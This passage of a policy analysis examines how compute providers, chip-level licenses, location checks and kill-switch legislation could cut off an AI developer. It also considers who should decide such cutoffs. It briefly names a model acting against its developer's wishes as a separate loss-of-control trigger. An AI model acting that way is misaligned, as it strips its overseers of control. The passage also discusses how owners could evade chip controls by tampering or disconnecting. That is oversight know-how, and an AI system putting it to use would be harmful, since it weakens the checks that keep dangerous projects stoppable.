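A cloud provider can cut off a customer because it controls the machines. If a developer owns its chips and the building they are in, no outside company can do the same. For example, SpaceX could reclaim Colossus 1 from Anthropic if Anthropic's models caused harm, but no provider could take Colossus 2 from SpaceX if Grok caused the same harm.

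A developer that owns its chips may still depend on a landlord or lender. It may keep the chips in a rented building, where the landlord could cut the power, or buy them with a loan that lets the lender repossess them. But landlords and lenders normally have these powers to make sure they are paid, so their contracts would need a safety condition to let them act on misuse.

### Supplies and legal orders

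Chipmakers can refuse to sell the developer more chips. Suppose two developers start with equal compute, and one doubles its supply every year while the other can't buy any more. After two years, the developer that was cut off has a quarter as much compute as the other. Losing access to new chips would hurt a developer trying to build the best models, but it could still run the models it already has.

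Withholding spare parts works even more slowly. If 5% of a cluster's chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, 77% would still work after five years. Nvidia could also stop supplying software updates, but the old software would keep running. Without security fixes, a dangerous model might become easier to steal.

Cutting off a data center's electricity is fast, but it stops everything in the building, including safety work. A utility usually can't refuse a paying customer without a legal reason, and some large data centers generate their own power.

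A court or government can instead order the developer to act, whoever owns the chips. Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) announced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would make developers of the most powerful systems keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems. *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* (James, 2026) reports that the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown and fine a developer up to $20 million a day. The bill covers models that cost at least $100 million to train.

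For a developer with revenue of $40 billion a year, the maximum fine would be about 18% of that revenue. But the order works only if the developer obeys it or the government can enforce it.

### Checking where a chip is

Hardware-enabled mechanisms are features built into a chip that report or limit its use after it is sold. The main designs come from *Secure, Governable Chips* by Aarne, Fist and Withers (2024), a RAND report by Kulp and colleagues (2024), and reports by Petrie and colleagues (2025) on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees". Ansari compares these designs in his paper on hardware and rates how close each is to working.

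The simplest mechanism checks a chip's location by timing a signal. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so the time limits how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = 300 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

Suppose a data center in Kuala Lumpur has to prove that its chips are not in China. A server in Singapore, about 300 kilometers away, gets a reply from one of the chips in 5 milliseconds, so that chip is at most 750 kilometers away. The nearest part of China, the island of Hainan, is nearly 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds.

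A slow reply proves much less, because a chip that takes 40 milliseconds to respond could be anywhere within 6,000 kilometers of the server, a range that includes both Kuala Lumpur and Beijing. Signals in optical fiber travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light and rarely take a straight route, so even a chip that is where its owner reported needs a server fairly close by to confirm it. Ansari cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that several dozen servers would be enough, at a cost of less than $1 million over several years.

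The test is reliable only if the secret key has stayed inside the chip. It also shows only where the chip is, not who is using it or for what. A developer that skipped all its safety tests would still pass the location test as long as its chips were in the right country.

### A license that expires

A renewable license would make owning a chip more like renting one. The chip would work at full speed only while it held a signed license, which would expire after a set time or number of operations. To renew the license, the chip would send a new random number to a licensing body, which would sign the number and return it with a new allowance. The chip would check the signature against a key the manufacturer built in. Because the number changes each time, the owner couldn't reuse an old license.

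A licensed chip would stop when its license ran out, so the licensing body wouldn't have to find a smuggled chip to stop it. An owner could block an order to switch off by disconnecting the chip from the internet, but disconnecting a licensed chip would only prevent it from getting its next license.

In the RAND design, a chip without a license falls to 1% of its normal performance. A 90-day training run would then take almost 25 years. Intel On Demand, which lets customers pay to unlock features of processors they already have, is a commercial precedent for the design.

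Petrie has proposed spreading thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each controlling a piece of circuitry that the chip needs. Each block takes fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use at most 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Ansari thinks the blocks may need to be larger to be properly protected against tampering.

Petrie and colleagues instead propose flexible guarantees, which would put a separate guard processor in a sealed enclosure with the AI chip. The guard would monitor everything going in and out, so it could enforce more detailed rules, such as a limit on total training compute. If somebody broke the seal, the guard would erase its secret keys and could permanently disable the chip. A single enclosure is easier to protect than thousands of blocks, but one flaw could defeat the whole system. Nobody has published an estimate of how much the guard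 would slow the chip down.

Refusing to renew a license stops a training run only if the license expires before the run ends. A developer with as many chips as Anthropic first leased at Colossus 1 could finish a run of 10^26 operations in about 13 days, so a 30-day license might not expire in time. If each license instead allowed a chip 10^20 operations, it would last about three days, and the developer would need five rounds of licenses to finish the run. But a four-day failure at the licensing body would then stop every chip that depended on it.

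Owners also have physical possession of their chips, which gives them more opportunity to tamper with them than a cloud customer has. Ansari argues that imperfect protection can be enough. For companies, it only has to make evading the license cost more than complying with it. A government with specialist laboratories could probably defeat the protection on a few chips, but would find it impractical to do so on thousands, and inspectors could look for signs that it had tried. He considers a secret change to the design before manufacture more serious, because every chip would then have the flaw.

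### Limits on linking chips together

The chips in a large training run constantly exchange results. If a chip could communicate quickly only with a small, fixed group of others, its owner could still serve users but would struggle to train a very large model. Aarne and colleagues discuss a version of this limit that the US Bureau of Industry and Security once raised for public comment, in which chips could exchange less than one gigabyte per second with anything outside their group.

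New training methods are making this limit less useful. The startup Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, using machines on several continents that exchanged results only once every 38 minutes. At two bytes per weight, the whole model is 20 gigabytes, which a connection at the proposed limit could carry in about 20 seconds, so the limit would hardly have slowed the run.

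The same exchange would take more than half an hour for a model with a trillion weights, so the limit might still hinder the largest runs. It is unclear whether methods that need little communication can produce models as good as the leading ones. Ansari also found no research on which limit would stop such training without disrupting legitimate scientific computing.

### How long it would take to replace today's chips

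Some of this technology already exists, but chips that can enforce a license against an unwilling owner don't. Aarne and colleagues' estimates for developing these chips and getting them into widespread use add up to 5.5 to 8 years. If companies started now, enough of the new chips would be in use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

| Mechanism | What exists now | What needs new chips | Time until most chips have it |
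|---|---|---|---|
| Location check | Nvidia software that estimates a chip's country | Strong protection against tampering | Possibly months for the software; years for the protected version |
| Renewable license | Secret keys and counters on chips such as the H100 | Secure counters and circuits that stop the chip | About 5.5 to 8 years |
| Limit on linking chips | Fast links within small groups of chips | A built-in limit on links outside the group | No good estimate, but probably at least as long |
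| Flexible guarantee | Designs, and some open-source components | The guard processor and its sealed enclosure | Several years to make it secure, then about four to spread |

A software update could add a weak form of licensing to existing chips by using their built-in counters. But chipmakers designed those counters to find faults, not to withstand tampering by the owner, and the owner could also refuse the update.

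If the world's compute doubled every year and every new chip had the licensing feature, the old chips would provide only a sixteenth of the total after four years. But they would still provide as much compute as the whole world had at the start, and nobody could switch them off through a license. These mechanisms might therefore limit the models of the 2030s but do little about copies of today's models.

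The delay also affects who could impose the mechanisms. The governments that control today's few leading chipmakers could require them, but if China or another country learns to make equally good chips without them, buyers will be able to avoid the mechanisms.

### Nvidia, Congress and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia opposes any switch that would let an outsider disable a chip without the owner's consent. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a built-in kill switch would be a permanent flaw that owners could not control and hackers could exploit. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to object, because Chinese regulators had summoned it a few days earlier over suspected backdoors in its H20 chip. Reber accepted software that owners choose to install, such as phone-finding services.

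In December 2025, Nvidia announced monitoring software, now called Fleet Intelligence, that customers could choose to install. It could estimate which country a chip was in from data about the chip and the time that data took to reach Nvidia's servers, according to a Reuters story retold by TechInformed. Nvidia told CNBC "There is no kill switch", according to Vietnam Star.

A smuggler would be unlikely to volunteer for location checks, so some members of Congress want to make them compulsory. They introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to detect restricted chips that had been smuggled to China. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes a broader case for tracking chips. It compares AI chips to uranium and argues that governments need to know where the chips are to keep them from terrorists and hostile states. It describes adding location checks through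 a software update as a fairly manageable technical problem, and enforcing export controls as a much harder one.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia was more positive in private. He told MIT Technology Review that its representatives responded in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account. His claim is plausible, though, because the company already had software that did part of this tracking.

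Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the central clause of the bill's March 2026 version, which only requires a way to verify whether somebody has illegally diverted an exported chip. The Commerce Department could choose to verify this through signals from the chip, statements by the company or inspections of the building. O'Grady (2026), in *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*, writes that the bill mandates a kill switch for chips, which is more than this clause requires. The clause doesn't cover chips that stay in the United States, so it wouldn't affect an American developer's own data centers there.

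Rehman thinks the bill is too weak. It allows "periodic" inspections, which might give a smuggler time to move chips into or out of a building before the inspectors arrive. Rehman would require random or short-notice visits instead. The bill also gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement.

Congress had not passed the bill by early December 2026, but it was close. In July, lawmakers moved to add three chip measures to the annual defense bill, and China denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On December 3, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signaled his support for the first time (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the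 last approval needed and that congressional leaders expected to release the text within days.

Nvidia has voluntarily moved part of the way toward compulsory checks. On November 30 it announced that it would require its Fleet Intelligence software for "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) based outside the United States. The software covered more than 100,000 chips by then, less than a third of the number SpaceX was leasing to Anthropic in June. Its cryptographic check that a chip is genuine and unaltered works only on Nvidia's two newest families of chips, according to daily.dev, so it leaves out the H100.

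If every neocloud must run the software, Nvidia can investigate one whose chips stop reporting, but it still can't turn them off. The keys and servers that confirm a chip's identity could later support a license, though, so both sides have reason to care about a bill that only covers chips' location.

### Attacks on a remote switch

O'Grady's main argument is that any remote switch gives attackers something to break into. O'Grady compares such a switch to the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 with built-in access for the government. Within a year a researcher had found a serious flaw in it. O'Grady admits that the comparison is imperfect, because the Clipper Chip threatened the privacy of messages, while a kill switch could make a service unavailable. But the danger of losing service grows as banks, power grids and water systems come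 to depend on AI.

The danger of an attacker shutting down chips depends partly on the design. If chips obey a signed order to stop, anyone who steals the signing key can shut them all down at once. In a simple license scheme, the thief can only issue licenses, which would defeat the controls but leave honest owners' chips running. To stop the chips, an attacker would have to keep the licensing body from sending renewals. The licensing body could prepare for that with backup servers and longer licenses, although longer licenses would also make it slower to stop a dangerous project.

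Whoever legitimately holds the keys could also abuse them. A government might refuse renewals to win a trade dispute or punish a company that had criticized it. Other countries would have good reason to worry, since the United States currently has the most influence over advanced chips. Ansari points out that international nuclear inspectors work with the consent of the countries they inspect and can't shut down a reactor remotely. O'Grady adds that Europe is already developing alternatives to American technology, partly because it fears Washington could switch that technology off.

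### Sharing the keys

To prevent such abuse, several researchers have proposed dividing control of the keys. Sastry and colleagues describe training runs that could start only after every required party had signed. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a license might need signatures from all or a majority of a chosen group of governments.

When a license expires by default and all five members of a group must sign to renew it, a dangerous project is hard to approve, but any one member can stop the chips by refusing to sign. If one signature is enough, no member can stop the chips alone, but any member can keep them running for a developer that the other four want to stop.

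Requiring more signatures also makes accidental shutdowns more likely. Suppose that each of the five governments independently fails to answer a renewal request 2% of the time:

| Signatures needed | Who can stop the chips | Who can keep them running | Chance that a renewal fails by accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of five | All five together | Any one | Almost zero |
| Three of five | Any three together | Any three together | About 1 in 13,000 |
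| Five of five | Any one | All five together | About 1 in 10 |

With three-day licenses, requiring all five governments to sign would cause about a dozen accidental shutdowns a year. A majority rule nearly eliminates these shutdowns and prevents any single government from abusing the switch, so it looks like the best of the three rules. It offers less protection if three of the five governments are close allies, or if one country can pressure the others.

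Nobody has built a working version of shared control, and Ansari rates it as speculative. The designers would still have to decide which governments belong to the group, how to replace a lost key, and what happens to the chips when a member stops responding.

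## Would anyone carry out the threat, and who should decide?

Nobody can yet switch off chips remotely against their owner's will, but a compute provider can already cut off a customer that rents chips from it. Cutting off a customer would lose the provider money, so a developer will take the threat seriously only if it believes the provider would accept that loss.

### What a cutoff would cost SpaceX

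The cost to a provider has four main parts:

cost of revocation = profit lost while the chips are idle + any fall in rent afterwards + damages owed to the customer + business lost from other customers

The lost rent would be very large for SpaceX. Renting compute to Anthropic and Google should soon bring in more than half of its revenue, though Udinmwen's report that it already does was probably slightly early. SpaceX's AI revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $7.6 billion, about 52% of the company's total, but Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, attributes that revenue to Grok and the coding company Cursor as well as to rent. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue*, gives rents for the two customers that will add up to about $12 billion a quarter from December. In the third quarter, SpaceX earned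 about $9.5 billion from everyone except Anthropic.

SpaceX would save little by leaving the chips idle. In May, the analyst Antoine Chkaiban estimated that SpaceX would keep more than $2.5 billion of the $3 billion to $4 billion he then expected Anthropic to pay it each year. Roytburg explains that SpaceX had already paid for the data center, so its only large remaining cost was electricity.

SpaceX might also struggle to find another tenant. Anthropic's rent of $3.1 billion a month will be more than three times Google's, and very few companies could take over a lease that size. OpenAI is one, but Musk was suing its leaders when he leased Colossus 1 to Anthropic. SpaceX could use the chips for Grok, but *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had trouble connecting Colossus 1 to its other data centers. SpaceX has also cut back its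 own AI projects. *Musk turns to selling rivals compute as AI efforts stagnate* (Kitson, 2026) reports that it disbanded the team behind Grok's image tools and that Musk has told technical staff to pay more attention to revenue per chip than to technical benchmarks.

All this depends on how scarce chips are. Suppose SpaceX cuts Anthropic off without notice, each idle month costs it $2.5 billion in profit, and new tenants then stay for a year:

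| | Chips are plentiful | Chips are scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Time to find new tenants | 3 months | Half a month |
| Profit lost while the chips are idle | $7.5 billion | $1.25 billion |
| New rent compared with Anthropic's | 10% lower, a loss of $3.7 billion | 20% higher, a gain of $7.4 billion |
| Result before damages and lost business | A loss of about $11 billion | A gain of about $6 billion |

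These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why scarcity makes the threat more credible and more dangerous. When chips are plentiful, a developer might reasonably doubt that SpaceX would give up $11 billion over a breach of a safety condition. When they are scarce, SpaceX would profit from a cutoff even if the developer had done nothing wrong, so it would have a reason to invent a breach. It could also use the threat to demand a higher price, which is the hold-up problem.

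SpaceX would also be more reluctant to cut Anthropic off immediately than to give 90 days' notice. During the notice period, it can look for new tenants while Anthropic is still paying, and the chips may never be idle, so the slow exit is fairly cheap for SpaceX. But an emergency might require an immediate cutoff.

Recent evidence on chip scarcity is mixed. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply in late 2026. But EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) found that rental prices for Nvidia's B200, H100 and H200 chips rose in the last week of November, while the price for the newer B300 fell.

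If rents keep falling, Anthropic may want to end its lease with SpaceX before SpaceX does. Anthropic told investors that its short-term compute costs "significantly more" than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts. Cape Fear Advisors expects that Anthropic would drop the SpaceX lease first. SpaceX can't gain much influence over Anthropic's conduct by threatening to take back chips that Anthropic no longer wants.

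SpaceX would probably owe damages only if it cut Anthropic off sooner than the lease allows and couldn't prove a breach. Other customers might welcome the removal of a company that had helped cause a disaster, but they would worry if the evidence was weak and Grok got the chips. SpaceX can probably survive losing a large tenant better than most companies that specialize in renting out AI chips, because it also earns money from rockets and satellite internet. Musk has said that lenders have almost entirely stopped funding companies without such outside income.

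Smaller sanctions are more credible because they cost the provider less. Few developers would believe that SpaceX would give up $3.1 billion a month over a late safety report, but developers might well believe that it would withhold 5,000 chips until the report arrived.

### Two customers that lost their cloud services

Cloud companies have carried out such threats against other kinds of customers. On January 9, 2021, three days after a mob attacked the US Capitol, Amazon told the social network Parler that it would suspend Parler's account the next night. Amazon said that over the previous several weeks it had reported 98 posts that encouraged violence, and that Parler had no effective way of removing such posts.

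Parler went offline early on January 11 and sued Amazon the same day. It argued that the contract gave it 30 days to fix a breach and that Amazon had conspired with Twitter, a Parler competitor. On January 21, in *Parler LLC v. Amazon Web Services*, Judge Barbara Rothstein refused to order Amazon to restore the service. She found that the contract let Amazon suspend a customer immediately, and she called the evidence of a conspiracy "dwindlingly slight".

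Parler's chief executive had expected the site to be back within a day, but other suppliers also dropped the company. It returned on February 15 with a smaller host, SkySilk. In 2022 its parent company bought a cloud business, which made it less dependent on outside providers.

The second case began in August 2025, when *The Guardian* and its partners reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft hired outside lawyers to investigate. On September 25 it announced that it had disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defense ministry, because Microsoft's terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft said it had relied on its own business records, which supported parts of the newspaper's account, and had not looked at the customer's content.

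According to *The Guardian*, the unit moved the recordings out of Microsoft's Dutch data center within days of the first article, about seven weeks before Microsoft announced its decision. The newspaper's intelligence sources said the unit planned to move them to Amazon's cloud. The surveillance may therefore have continued after the cutoff, without Microsoft's involvement. There was no public lawsuit, and Microsoft kept supplying other services to the ministry, including cybersecurity.

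These cases show that large providers will enforce their terms when public pressure is strong enough, and that a provider doesn't always need to read a customer's files to find a breach. The Parler case also suggests that American courts are reluctant to make a provider restore service if its contract allows immediate suspension.

The Parler and Microsoft cases are weaker evidence about a leading AI developer. Parler brought in a tiny part of Amazon's revenue, and Microsoft withdrew only some services from one part of a larger customer. Neither company gave up close to a third of its revenue. Parler also took five weeks to return, even though it needed only ordinary servers, which many companies rent out. A developer that had to replace hundreds of thousands of AI chips would probably need much longer.

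The facts may also be harder to establish than they were with Parler, whose posts anyone could read. If somebody uses Claude to plan an attack, a provider would have to find out how much Claude helped and whether Anthropic could reasonably have stopped it.

As of early December 2026, no compute provider is publicly known to have cut off a leading AI developer over its safety or conduct. The US government made the best-documented attempt that year to use a supply relationship against such a developer, Anthropic, because it objected to the limits the company had put on its model.

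### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Anthropic's contracts barred the Pentagon from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused. In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, as Nolan (2026) recounts in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

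The announcement initially seemed to threaten Anthropic's access to computing power. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, wrote on X that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all do business with the military, so if Hegseth could have enforced this, they might have had to choose between their defense contracts and renting chips to Anthropic.

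The law behind the designation is much narrower. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act lets an agency exclude a supplier from its own contracts and from subcontracts for work done for that agency. Amazon therefore couldn't use Claude in its work for the Pentagon, but it could apparently still rent Anthropic the chips that run Claude for other customers. SpaceX, also a military contractor, leased Colossus 1 to Anthropic about two months after the designation.

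The direct financial loss was also small. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) reports that government contracts bring in less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue. But Anthropic warned investors that the government's attitude could affect its commercial customers and partners, and some of those partners supply its compute.

SpaceX may be the easiest of them to pressure. It told its investors that good relations with government agencies are critical to its business, and once the initial period ends, it can end the lease without giving a reason. An official who wanted to punish Anthropic might not need the 2018 law. There is no public evidence that anyone has asked SpaceX to end the lease.

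The Supreme Court held unanimously in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials can't coerce private companies into punishing speech the officials dislike. But Anthropic would have to prove coercion, which would be hard if SpaceX could simply say it wanted its chips back.

The courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's actions. In August a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic, finding that the government had retaliated against the company and violated its First Amendment rights. On September 25 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the designation under the 2018 law by two votes to one.

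The majority thought the Pentagon had a legitimate worry about whether Claude would work when needed. Anthropic's restrictions had stopped the model from doing tasks for government users more than once, and the two sides had disagreed over whether the contract allowed its use in an ongoing military operation. The majority also rejected the First Amendment claim because it thought the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for supporting AI regulation.

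On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argued in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. The court had apparently not decided by November 20, when Morse's article appeared.

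A military reasonably wants tools that do what it asks, and it can choose another supplier if Anthropic's won't. The designation went further, because it also stopped other contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. The dispute matters for conditional provision because Anthropic treats the limits on Claude as safety measures, while the Pentagon treated them as a security risk. If compute depended on a vague condition about harm, a government could argue that a developer was causing harm by refusing to arm its soldiers. The threat of losing compute could then push the developer to remove its safeguards.

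### Who should decide?

Four kinds of body could decide whether a developer has broken a condition and should lose compute:

| Decider | Speed | Knowledge | Conflict of interest | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute provider | Minutes to days | Knows its own machines but little about how people use the model | Severe if it competes with the developer or has invested in it | To its shareholders, and to a court if it breaks the contract |
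| Regulator | Days to months | Can demand records from the developer and all its suppliers, if the law allows | Political pressure; its government may also be a customer | To elected officials and the courts |
| Court | Days for an urgent order, months or years for a full case | Relies mostly on what the two sides present | Usually the least | Gives public reasons, and a higher court can overturn it |
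| Independent panel | Days, if its members are already in place | Can include experts and have access to secret evidence | Depends on who appoints and pays its members | Weak, unless it publishes its decisions and a court can review them |

Of the four, only the provider can always act within minutes, but it may also have the most to gain or lose from the finding.

A regulator could see more than any single provider, such as whether a developer had moved a dangerous model from SpaceX to Amazon. It is also more accountable than a company, at least in principle, but the Pentagon case shows that accountability may not be enough. The Pentagon was a party to the contract dispute and also decided that Anthropic was a risk. A regulator that bought no AI from the companies it supervised would have less of a conflict of interest, but a president could still pressure it.

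Courts are more independent, but they can be too slow. Judge Rothstein took ten days to refuse Parler's request. The Pentagon case had lasted about seven months when the D.C. Circuit ruled, and it isn't over. A ruling that takes ten days comes too late to stop an attack, and seven months without chips is long enough for a developer to fall far behind its competitors. Judges also often defer to the government on national security, so their protection may be weakest when a developer most needs it.

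An independent panel could be faster if the parties appointed it when they signed the contract. Under British construction law, either side of a building dispute can refer it to an adjudicator, who normally has 28 days to decide. Both sides must obey the decision until a court or arbitrator makes a final one, which can keep a builder from going bankrupt while it waits for a trial. A compute panel would need to decide within days, but its decisions could be binding in the same way.

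The panel's weakness is that the companies would create it. If SpaceX chose all the members, Anthropic would have little reason to trust them. Each company could choose one member, and those two could choose a third, as often happens in arbitration. This would protect the companies from each other, but it would not protect the public if both wanted to keep a profitable but dangerous service running. A regulator should therefore be able to bring a case to the panel, and to overrule it under a published law.

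The best arrangement is probably to let the provider suspend part of a service for a few days in an emergency, have the panel decide whether to continue the suspension, and allow a court to review the panel's decision. The provider's conflict of interest would do less damage if its decision could last only three days.

### The minimum for a fair process

The process would need published triggers, so that a developer knows what to avoid. These have to be narrower than "harm" or "misuse". Anthropic estimates that customers who violated its usage policy supplied 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Cape Fear Advisors. The estimate doesn't show how serious the violations were. But if any violation were enough, SpaceX could find a reason to revoke the compute at any time.

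A better trigger would require both a serious harm and a failure by the developer, such as not blocking an attacker's account within six hours of receiving evidence. This trigger would not cover a model acting against its developer's wishes, so the contract would need a separate one for loss of control.

The provider should then have to show its evidence. Parler knew which posts Amazon objected to, but a developer accused on the basis of a secret police report would not know what evidence to respond to. If the police need secrecy, a panel member with security clearance could read the report and give the developer a summary. The provider should also have to state why a smaller step would not work. Similarly, the 2018 law requires the head of the agency to determine in writing that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available".

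An emergency suspension can come before the hearing, but it should have a time limit. Under the 2018 law, an agency can act first in an urgent case and must then notify the supplier "as soon as practicable". The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had notified Anthropic promptly and given it a fair chance to respond, while Anthropic argues that the Pentagon skipped the notice Congress required. A fixed limit would avoid most of that dispute. For example, a suspension could end automatically after 72 hours unless the panel renewed it.

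The developer should be able to appeal at a full hearing within about two weeks, and the provider should have to keep the chips available until the panel rules. At $3.1 billion a month, two weeks' rent is about $1.4 billion, so the parties should decide in advance who pays it. The developer could pay the rent to an independent third party, which would give it to the provider if the panel upheld the suspension and otherwise return it. The provider would then lose money if it suspended a developer without good evidence, as would a developer that prolonged a case it expected to lose.

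Finally, the suspension notice should state what the developer must do to get its chips back, such as closing a set of accounts or passing a particular test. The panel should decide whether the developer has done it, since the provider might prefer to keep the chips. A developer with no way to get its chips back has little reason to fix the problem and a strong reason to move to another supplier.

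### Acting too early or too late

This process would still make mistakes. A provider that acts on a false report interrupts a service that people rely on, while one that waits for proof may let an attack continue. A simple rule is to suspend when

p × e × H > W

where p is the chance that the report is true, H is the harm that would happen during the wait for a decision, e is the share of that harm the suspension would prevent, and W is the cost of the disruption. W counts whether or not the report is true, because innocent users lose their service in either case.

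Suppose that suspending all of Anthropic's compute at SpaceX for three days would cost Anthropic and its users $300 million, and that the suspected attack could do $30 billion of damage. If the suspension would stop the attack completely, it is worth doing if the report has more than a 1% chance of being true. But Anthropic has other suppliers, so the suspension might prevent only a tenth of the damage. The report would then need at least a 10% chance of being true.

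If an attack could do $1 billion of damage and a suspension would stop it completely, the report must have at least a 30% chance of being true for the suspension to be worth its cost. If the suspension would prevent only a tenth of the damage, it would cost more than it saves even if the report were certainly true. Closing the attackers' accounts might work better and cost almost nothing, which is another reason to let the developer act first.

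The formula also helps justify a short time limit. If the disruption cost $100 million a day, a 90-day suspension would cost $9 billion, and its effects would probably get worse as customers left for good. A provider can reasonably suspend service for three days on weak evidence if someone else checks that evidence before the cost grows.

But very large harms can distort the calculation. If someone claims that a model might cause human extinction, H is so large that the formula justifies a suspension on almost no evidence. A competitor or a hostile official could exploit this, and a provider that acted on every such claim would never keep a service running. Ignoring all of them would also be reckless, since some AI developers, including Anthropic, warn that the technology could pose this risk.

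A minimum standard of evidence would limit this problem, and the standard could rise with the length of the suspension. Specific, credible evidence might be enough for a three-day suspension. To extend it by a month, the panel would have to find that a breach had more likely than not occurred, and to end the contract it would need clear proof. Similarly, in criminal law, the police can arrest someone on reasonable suspicion or probable cause, but a court needs much stronger proof to convict.
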